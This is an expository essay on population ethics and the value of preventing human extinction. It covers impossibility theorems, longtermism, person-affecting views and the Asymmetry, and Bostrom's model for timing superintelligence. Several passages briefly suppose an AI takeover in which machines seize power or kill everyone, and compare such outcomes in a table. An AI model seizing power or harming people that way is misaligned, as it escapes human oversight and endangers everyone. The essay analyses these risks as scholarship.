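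This reply does not address another implication of the rule. If the total view has any positive probability, however small, the rule ranks some vast population of lives barely above the effective critical level over any population of excellent lives. Someone whom the theorems have made uncertain about the Repugnant Conclusion would then act as if something very close to it were true. Greaves and Ord think this may justify changing the rule for extreme cases, and they do not consider it unreasonable to reject the rule altogether. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on the problem of a common scale and another on the problem of extreme theories.

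The total view may also not be the only one whose stakes grow without limit. Greaves and Ord mention a "Reverse Total View", which values every population at minus its total welfare, but they find it completely implausible. The only serious exception that they know of is critical-level views with a very high critical level. Yet WUN, the theory that Arrhenius and Bykvist defended in 1995, is another exception if future generations contain enough bad lives, because it limits the value of happy lives but not the disvalue of miserable ones. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, objects that views that treat happiness and suffering asymmetrically can also be unbounded.

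Suppose one future life in ten has a welfare of −100 and the rest have a welfare of 100. On the total view, every ten lives then add 800. A second view counts good lives the same but bad lives a hundred times as heavily, so the same ten lives add 900 − 10,000 = −9,100. Both figures grow in proportion to the number of lives, so a larger future no longer gives the total view more influence over the result. If these are the only two views, a probability of just over 8% for the second makes a longer future bad in expectation. The theorems do not assign probabilities to views, so we cannot use them to judge whether 8% is too high.

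### Improving a future that will exist anyway

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, concede that preventing extinction may only be better than the best ways of helping people now on controversial population axiologies. But they argue that strong longtermism does not depend on the value of preventing extinction, because we might also be able to improve a future that will contain many people whatever we do.

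Their main example is artificial superintelligence. Such a system might take power itself, or a dictator might use it to make a regime permanent. A vast civilisation could exist in either case, so how well its members live would be at stake. If 10¹⁴ people will exist anyway, it is better on the total, average and critical-level views for them to live at welfare level 60 than at 40.

Longtermists reach the figure of 10¹⁴ future lives in two ways. Greaves and MacAskill assume that humanity lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, a million years or 10,000 centuries, with ten billion lives per century. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021), Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley start from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years until the Earth becomes uninhabitable. With ten billion lives per century, that chance alone contributes 10¹⁴ expected lives, so they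 describe the figure as a minimum.

Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of 10¹⁴ expected future lives deliberately leaves out space settlement and digital minds. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴. With 10¹⁴ lives, their figures imply that further asteroid detection and pandemic prevention would achieve less than malaria nets for the same money, even on the total view. Only their AI example does better, and they acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports its numbers.

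When Greaves and MacAskill discuss population ethics, they cite the 1995 report by Arrhenius and Bykvist, not the theorems. They cite it for the possibility that humanity's future will be bad on balance. If so, preventing extinction would be a mistake, but making the future less bad would still be worthwhile.

In a *Summary* of Greaves and MacAskill's paper, Thornley goes further and says that steering superintelligence towards the right values is important on all plausible moral views. But views that agree a change is an improvement can still disagree about how large it is. On Sider's GV with a dampening factor of 0.9, raising everyone's welfare from 40 to 60 in a population of 10¹⁴ adds 200 units of value. Raising only a hundred of them adds 99.997% as much. Someone who accepted GV would welcome a better far future without thinking that it mattered much more than helping a hundred people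 today. Some person-affecting views do not even count a better far future as an improvement, because they treat outcomes with different people as incomparable. Greaves and MacAskill reject these views as implausible for that reason.

Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many views behave like simple sums when there is a large enough background population, meaning lives that our choices cannot affect. If a trillion such lives have an average welfare of 10, adding a million lives at 40 raises the average by about 0.00003, and adding two million raises it by about twice as much. The average view then works like a critical-level view with a critical level of 10. This makes extinction a great loss if future lives would be better than the background average, but a great gain if they would be worse. The effect requires the background population to be much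 larger than the future one, so the people who have lived so far would not be enough for a future of 10¹⁴ lives.

### Does the climate argument carry over?

Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears have their own reasons for thinking that policymakers need not wait for population ethics to be settled. One is that different views may recommend the same policy. They describe a programme to improve girls' education and women's status in developing countries. It improves the participants' lives and leads some of them to have fewer children, which counts against it on the total view. But it also slows climate change, which makes many more good lives possible later. Total and average welfare both rise, so the total and average views both favour the programme.

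They tentatively extend this argument to extinction. Economic growth and better technology might reduce the danger of war and pandemics while raising average welfare. The total and average views could then support the same policies, without shifting major resources into projects that only reduce existential risk.

This helps only when a policy has such side benefits. If a project only makes survival more likely, the total and average views can still have conflicting implications about it. Even when both views support a project, a government has to decide how much to spend on it. Arrhenius and his co-authors recognise the same difficulty in climate policy, where a politician with limited political capital may need to know how much worse the second-best option is.

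They also argue that real policies never involve populations of unlimited size. We could follow the total view up to some enormous limit, such as 10⁸⁰ people, and let the value of extra people level off beyond it. They prove that such a view avoids the original Repugnant Conclusion and meets the conditions in Arrhenius's 2000 theorem when those conditions are restricted to populations below the limit.

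They point out that a similar problem may return within the limit. Suppose the limit is 10⁵⁸ people, and an excellent life contains a hundred times as much welfare as a life barely worth living. For any excellent population smaller than 10⁵⁶, there is still a better one of lives barely worth living. They leave open whether this is bad enough to support new impossibility theorems. A more basic obstacle to using the proposal in the case against extinction is that it follows the total view for every population that policy could affect. They say that it will not suit people who favour average or person-affecting views, and these are the people most likely to doubt that extinction would be a great loss.

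### A borrowed method

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, uses the same kind of proof as Arrhenius for a different purpose, though he mentions Arrhenius only once, in a note on a condition about equality. He proves that critics who reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, however large the future is and however much we could do for it, must also reject principles that are hard to deny.

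His simplest results compare two outcomes. In this example, each has one present person and two future people. In the first, the present person has a great life and the future people have okay lives. In the second, the present person has an okay life and two different future people have great lives. Critics can deny that the second outcome is better, because it is better for nobody who exists in both.

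But suppose it makes no difference who has which life. Then the second outcome is exactly as good as a third outcome with the same three people as the first, in which the present person and one future person have great lives and the other future person has an okay life. This third outcome is better than the first because it benefits one person and harms nobody. So if "better than" is transitive, the second outcome must also be better than the first.

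Wilkinson gives another proof for critics who might reply that it does matter who has which life. It assumes only that outcomes with equal numbers of people are comparable. If, as the critic claims, favouring the future in this way is never an improvement, he can arrange three outcomes in a circle, each at least as good as the next, so all three must be equally good. But improving one person's life in one of them produces an outcome that is better than the others, which contradicts the critic's claim.

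Attempts to help the distant future usually have a low chance of success, so Wilkinson also considers risk. He starts with a certainty of great future lives, then repeatedly lowers their probability by a tiny amount while making the lives vastly better if they come about. If each step lowers the probability by one in a million, 999,000 steps bring it down to one in a thousand. To reject the argument, a critic must say that at some point no gain, however large, makes up for another tiny drop in probability.

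To apply these results to extinction, Wilkinson typically adds the principle that if a change would be an improvement by itself, then making it and adding someone with an excellent life is not worse than making no change. It follows that a larger future with better lives can be better than a smaller future with worse ones, even if it leaves present people somewhat worse off. This supports measures such as strengthening healthcare systems, which could both improve future lives and reduce the risk of extinction.

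But in all these comparisons, the smaller future still contains some people, and the larger one also brings higher welfare. The proofs do not cover the choice between a history that ends with the present generation and one that continues without benefiting anyone who would exist anyway. Someone can accept all of Wilkinson's results and still deny that preventing happy lives makes extinction bad.

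Wilkinson suspects that rejecting longtermism on moral grounds has worse implications than accepting it, and suggests that critics should dispute the facts instead. Arrhenius's theorems make the first claim harder to establish. If every population axiology violates some compelling condition, everyone has to give one up, and Wilkinson has to show that critics of longtermism must give up more than others do. The total view satisfies all the principles in Wilkinson's proofs, but it implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

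## Views that give no value to adding happy people, and the ranking of catastrophic risks (2009–2026)

People who deny that extinction is bad because it prevents happy lives usually hold a person-affecting view. This view also seems to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because a vast population of barely good lives need not be better for anyone. In *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, Arrhenius (2009) concluded that it does not solve the problem, because most versions have implausible results of their own and the more acceptable ones still allow the Repugnant Conclusion.

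Much depends on whether existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing. Suppose it cannot. In Arrhenius's Bliss or Hell Case, an extreme form of the non-identity problem, two possible future populations are the same size but consist of different people. Everyone in the first would have a hellish life, everyone in the second would have an excellent life, and present people would fare equally well either way. The second outcome is not better for anyone, so a view that counts an outcome as better only if it is better for someone cannot rank it higher.

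The Asymmetry avoids this result by treating a miserable life as worse for a person than no life. But if the lives in the first future are barely worth living instead of hellish, the Asymmetry does not imply that the excellent future is better either. Arrhenius also doubts that its two halves are compatible. If a happy life is no better for someone than non-existence because nobody would have missed out had the person never existed, then by the same reasoning a miserable life is no worse, because nobody would have been spared it.

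He also describes three outcomes that each contain two of three groups. Here each group is a single person:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | does not exist | 5 |
| Ben | 5 | 10 | does not exist |
| Cleo | does not exist | 5 | 10 |

B is better than A for Ben, and worse for nobody if we ignore people who exist in only one of the two. By the same reasoning, C is better than B and A is better than C, so the ranking is circular. In their preface to the working-paper volume *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations*, Campbell and Torpman (2023) report that the philosopher Melinda Roberts argues that her version of the person-affecting idea avoids such circles. The Bliss or Hell Case involves no circle, so it needs a separate answer.

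Arrhenius finds two versions more acceptable. One holds that a happy life is better for a person than no life, in the sense that a guardian angel who cared only about that person would choose it. This version is compatible with the total view, so it doesn't make extinction less bad.

The other, which he calls Soft Comparativism, counts everyone's welfare but subtracts something when people are worse off than they could have been. All three outcomes in the table are equally good on this version, because each has 15 units of welfare and one person with the same complaint. But it still implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose ten people could either live at welfare level 10, for a value of 100, or live at level 1 alongside 200 extra people who also live at level 1. The second outcome has 210 units of welfare. Subtracting the 90 units that the original ten lose leaves 120, so it ranks higher.

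Giving absolute priority to avoiding such losses would block this result, but then a slight loss to one existing person would outweigh the difference between a future of excellent lives and one of lives barely worth living. Without that priority, Soft Comparativism implies that extinction is at least as great a loss as it is on the total view, because future lives still count in full and people who die early also have a complaint.

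### Does the Asymmetry make extinction good?

The philosopher Nils Holtug argued in 2004 that the Asymmetry favours extinction. Mogensen (2023) quotes his reasoning in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. If humanity continued, a few of the billions of future people would surely be miserable. Their misery would count against creating them, while everyone else's happiness would count for nothing.

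Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With eight billion people alive, it saves eight million lives in expectation. If survival would lead to 10¹⁴ future lives, the estimate Greaves and MacAskill use, the policy also adds 10¹¹ future lives in expectation. If one future life in 1,000 is miserable, about 10⁸ of the added lives are miserable.

| View | In favour of the policy | Against it | Verdict |
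|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting, counting only existing people | 8 million lives saved | Nothing | Better |
| Total | 8 million lives saved and almost 10¹¹ happy future lives | 10⁸ miserable lives | Far better, unless a miserable life is about a thousand times as bad as a happy life is good |
| Asymmetry, as Holtug reads it | 8 million lives saved | 10⁸ miserable lives | Worse, if a miserable life is more than 8% as bad as saving a life is good |

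If a miserable life is as bad as saving a life is good, Holtug's reading supports the policy only when fewer than one future life in 12,500 is miserable. A longer future makes the policy harder to support, because the number of miserable lives grows while the number of people alive today stays the same.

Mogensen replies that Holtug assumes something bad plus something neutral must be bad overall, which people who accept the Asymmetry already have a reason to reject. Suppose Afryea could live alone at welfare level 5, or at 5 alongside Beom-seok at 1. If adding a good life is neutral, the second outcome is not worse than the first. A third outcome, with both at 4, is better than the second because total welfare is higher and equally distributed. The third therefore cannot be worse than the first, even though it combines a loss to Afryea with the addition of a supposedly neutral life. John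 Broome calls such neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out bad things, and he considers this greediness a reason to reject neutrality.

A similar argument applies to miserable lives. Adding two people at welfare level 1 does not make Afryea's world worse. Adding one person at −1 and the other at 5 instead seems better than that, because the gain to one is twice the loss to the other. Adding a miserable life and a happy life together would then be no worse than adding neither.

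This argument works only if a gain to one person can make up for pushing another person's welfare below zero. Knutsson rejects General Non-Extreme Priority because it allows this kind of trade-off. Someone who holds the Asymmetry because they think no amount of happiness for others can make up for misery can therefore resist Mogensen's reply and accept Holtug's conclusion.

Greedy neutrality also makes it harder to argue against extinction. Suppose Afryea's welfare rises from 5 to 6 and Beom-seok is added at 1. This is not better than Afryea living alone at 5. If it were, a world with both at 5, which is better still, would also be better than Afryea living alone at 5. But that world only adds a good life, which is not an improvement under neutrality. Adding Beom-seok therefore cancels Afryea's gain. In the policy example, the 10¹¹ added lives might cancel both the misery and the benefit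 of saving eight million people, leaving the policy neither better nor worse than doing nothing.

Mogensen warns that adding neutral lives could also cancel out other reasons for survival. One such reason comes from SJ Beard and Patrick Kaczmarek, who argue that letting humanity die out would wrong past people by wasting the sacrifices they made for later generations.

Treating extra lives as neutral therefore does not let us ignore them. In *Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives*, the philosopher Katie Steele reaches the related conclusion, as Campbell and Torpman summarise it, that the case for reducing threats to humanity's survival does not depend greatly on the total view. Our predictions about people who might exist later also affect how strong our reasons are to help or burden the present generation.

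### Thornley's dilemma

Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* begins with a choice between two $4,500 donations. One saves a child from malaria, giving the child 70 more years of good life. The other reduces the risk of extinction by one in 10¹⁶. If survival would lead to 10¹⁷ good lives of about 70 years each, the second donation adds ten such lives in expectation, or 700 years. Person-affecting views explain why someone might still choose to save the child, who already exists.

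These views differ in what creating happy people can justify. Very hard views, as Thornley calls them, forbid creating happy people if doing so also creates miserable people or harms anyone who would exist anyway. On hard views, enough happiness among new people can justify creating some miserable ones, but not harming people who would exist anyway. On soft views, it can justify both. Holtug's reading of the Asymmetry resembles a very hard view, while Mogensen's leaves room for the other two. None of these views requires us to create happy people for their own sake.

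Thornley's objection uses fission, a thought experiment Parfit made famous, in which one person splits into several. He argues that person-affecting views either have implications in fission cases like the ones their supporters want to avoid, or abandon the spirit of the idea that an outcome can be better only by being better for someone.

The dilemma might arise if Ana could split into a thousand people, each with her memories and a good life ahead, but only through great sacrifices by everyone else. If all thousand lives count as benefits to Ana, the others may have to make those sacrifices, much as the total view can require sacrifices to create new people. But if the thousand count as new people whose happiness adds nothing, the view gives no weight to lives that Ana may regard as her own future.

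A defender could reply that surviving as a thousand people is hardly better for Ana than surviving as one. This is plausible, but the defender would have to explain why the other 999 good lives matter so little if each continues Ana's life as fully as the first. Even if the dilemma succeeds, it does not settle the choice between the donations, because, as Thornley grants, someone can reject person-affecting views and still have other reasons to help the child.

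Person-affecting views do not always rank extinction prevention low. At $4,500 per life, saving eight million people through malaria donations would cost $36 billion. If the policy in the example costs less than that, it saves more existing people per dollar than the malaria donation. If we count years of life instead, with 40 left for the average person and 70 for the child, the policy would have to cost less than about $21 billion.

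### Extinction and smaller catastrophes

Whether extinction deserves priority over other disasters depends partly on whether humanity would recover from them. Alexandrie and Eden (2023) examine this question in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, granting that the value of policies to prevent disasters depends on how many good lives they add. They assume that governments already spend money where it does the most for people now alive. The best use of a longtermist's extra money then depends on the share of all present and future lives that a disaster would destroy, divided by the share of present lives it would destroy, a ratio that equals 1 for extinction.

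For a smaller disaster, the ratio is below 1 if the population recovers. But in standard economic models of fertility, a disaster that destroys people and productive resources in equal proportion leaves the survivors with the same incentives to have children as before, so the population stays smaller. Suppose a war would kill 10% of people and destroy 10% of resources. Cutting its probability by one percentage point saves eight million present lives in expectation, and 10¹¹ future lives if the loss is permanent, the same numbers as for the extinction policy.

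Permanent losses would also reverse Parfit's judgment about the two nuclear wars. If the war that killed 99% of people left the population at 1% of its previous size forever, the gap between peace and that war would be 99 times the gap between that war and the one that killed everyone.

In Thomas Malthus's model, by contrast, natural resources limit the population, so it grows back after a disaster. Even in this model, a permanent increase in resources could permanently raise the population, so preventing extinction need not be the best way to add future lives. Alexandrie and Eden urge caution about their estimates, which require the causes of population size to remain stable far into the future. That is a demanding assumption if humanity lasts a million years. A small change in family norms could erase the loss within a few centuries, so their case against assuming recovery is stronger than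 their case for expecting the losses to last.

### Bad futures and successor minds

Some catastrophes would leave a large population with bad lives. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters involving suffering*, is most concerned about suffering that would vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far. He does not consider the absence of new happy lives a disaster, just as he does not think a lifeless planet needs fixing. The deaths involved in extinction matter to him in the same way as deaths in any other disaster.

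Knutsson's main argument concerns who bears the risk. We may drive a little faster to get an injured person to hospital, even if this slightly endangers pedestrians, but not to make someone else's pleasure more intense. He thinks risking terrible futures to create happy ones is like speeding for the sake of pleasure. The potential victims cannot consent, and the people who would be happy in a good future are probably not the ones who would suffer in a bad one.

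He concludes that we should generally try to prevent extinction only in ways that do not also increase the risk of severe suffering on a large scale. Preventing great wars could pass this test, as could some AI safety measures. The policy in the earlier example might fail it, because survival itself brings 10⁸ miserable lives. A critic can object that this gives too little weight to the eight million people the policy would save, who also face serious harm without consenting to it.

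AI could lead to several of these outcomes. A takeover might kill everyone and leave no conscious beings behind, or replace humans with machines that have good or bad lives. Greaves and MacAskill use "human" to include descendants with at least our moral status, even non-biological ones, so some of these outcomes might not count as extinction by their definition. Mogensen suggests that someone concerned with the values that govern the future might accept very alien successors, provided they became alien for the right reasons. Machines that seized power by killing us probably wouldn't meet that condition.

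The table applies three views to such outcomes, assuming that 10¹⁴ lives would follow wherever minds with welfare remain.

| Outcome | Counting only existing people | Total view | Asymmetry, as Holtug reads it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies and no minds follow | Eight billion people lose their remaining years | The same loss, plus all future welfare | The same loss, but no future misery |
| Humans live on under a regime that makes most lives miserable | Depends on how present people fare | Worse than extinction if total welfare is negative | Worse than extinction |
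| Machines without welfare replace humans | Same as extinction | Same as extinction | Same as extinction |
| Machines with good lives replace humans | Same as extinction | Possibly better than human survival | Same as extinction |
| Machines with miserable lives replace humans | Same as extinction | Worse than extinction | Worse than extinction |

On the total view, how bad an AI takeover would be depends heavily on whether machines can have welfare. Mogensen notes that digital minds might be easy to copy and might have much better or worse lives than any animal, but that it is very hard to reason in advance about what they would be like. For those who count only existing people, the takeover would be equally bad whatever the machines were like, because eight billion people would die in any case.

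A regime that made future lives barely worth living would divide the views differently. On the total view, lowering everyone's welfare from 50 to 1 destroys 98% of the future's value, so it is nearly as bad as preventing those lives. But if different people would have lived without the regime, the Asymmetry may imply that nothing is lost, as in the second version of Arrhenius's Bliss or Hell Case. The views Thornley calls wide avoid this implication by treating people in one possible future as counterparts of those in another. Someone with a wide view could care a great deal about preventing such a regime without thinking that extinction is worse because future people would never exist.

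### When to build superintelligence

The choice of view also affects how long to wait before building superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by lowering death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, launching increases their life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or when *x* is below about 97%.

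This figure applies to a choice between launching immediately and never launching, and it depends on how much superintelligence would extend life. If the average remaining life rose to only 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33%. Most people would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and longer waits become worthwhile if the model allows for this caution. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves over time, many of his models favour reaching the necessary capability quickly, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

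The total view can favour much longer delays. Suppose that the risk is now 20% and that one person in 40 dies during a year's wait. Waiting then increases existing people's life expectancy only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. But if survival would lead to a million years with ten billion people alive at a time, a reduction of less than 0.003 percentage points is enough for the total view to favour waiting, even if each of the 200 million people who die during the wait loses 1,400 years of life.

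Bostrom leaves future generations and digital minds out of his analysis and says that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Even on a person-affecting view, the calculation does not show that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable, because existing people may care about their grandchildren or about humanity continuing after them, and life expectancy does not measure how much they value these things.

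### Arrhenius on unlikely catastrophes

In a 2026 lecture in Lund on climate change, Arrhenius called a focus on what is likely to happen "a very poor basis for decisions", according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *The climate debate underestimates the risk of catastrophic outcomes*. People buy fire insurance even though their house will probably not burn down. He wants the climate debate to cover unlikely catastrophes and to include open discussion of which risks we are willing to take.

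He also rejected the idea that researchers should play down serious risks to avoid frightening people into inaction. His institute studied about 9,000 people in 14 countries and found that only 3% of the most worried had low support for climate measures, compared with 41% of the least worried. These figures do not prove that worry causes support, but they give no sign that it paralyses people.

Arrhenius told the audience that most people who will ever exist will live in the future, and that we can greatly affect their life prospects. This is a reason to care how well future people live, and someone can accept that reason without thinking that adding happy people would make the world better.
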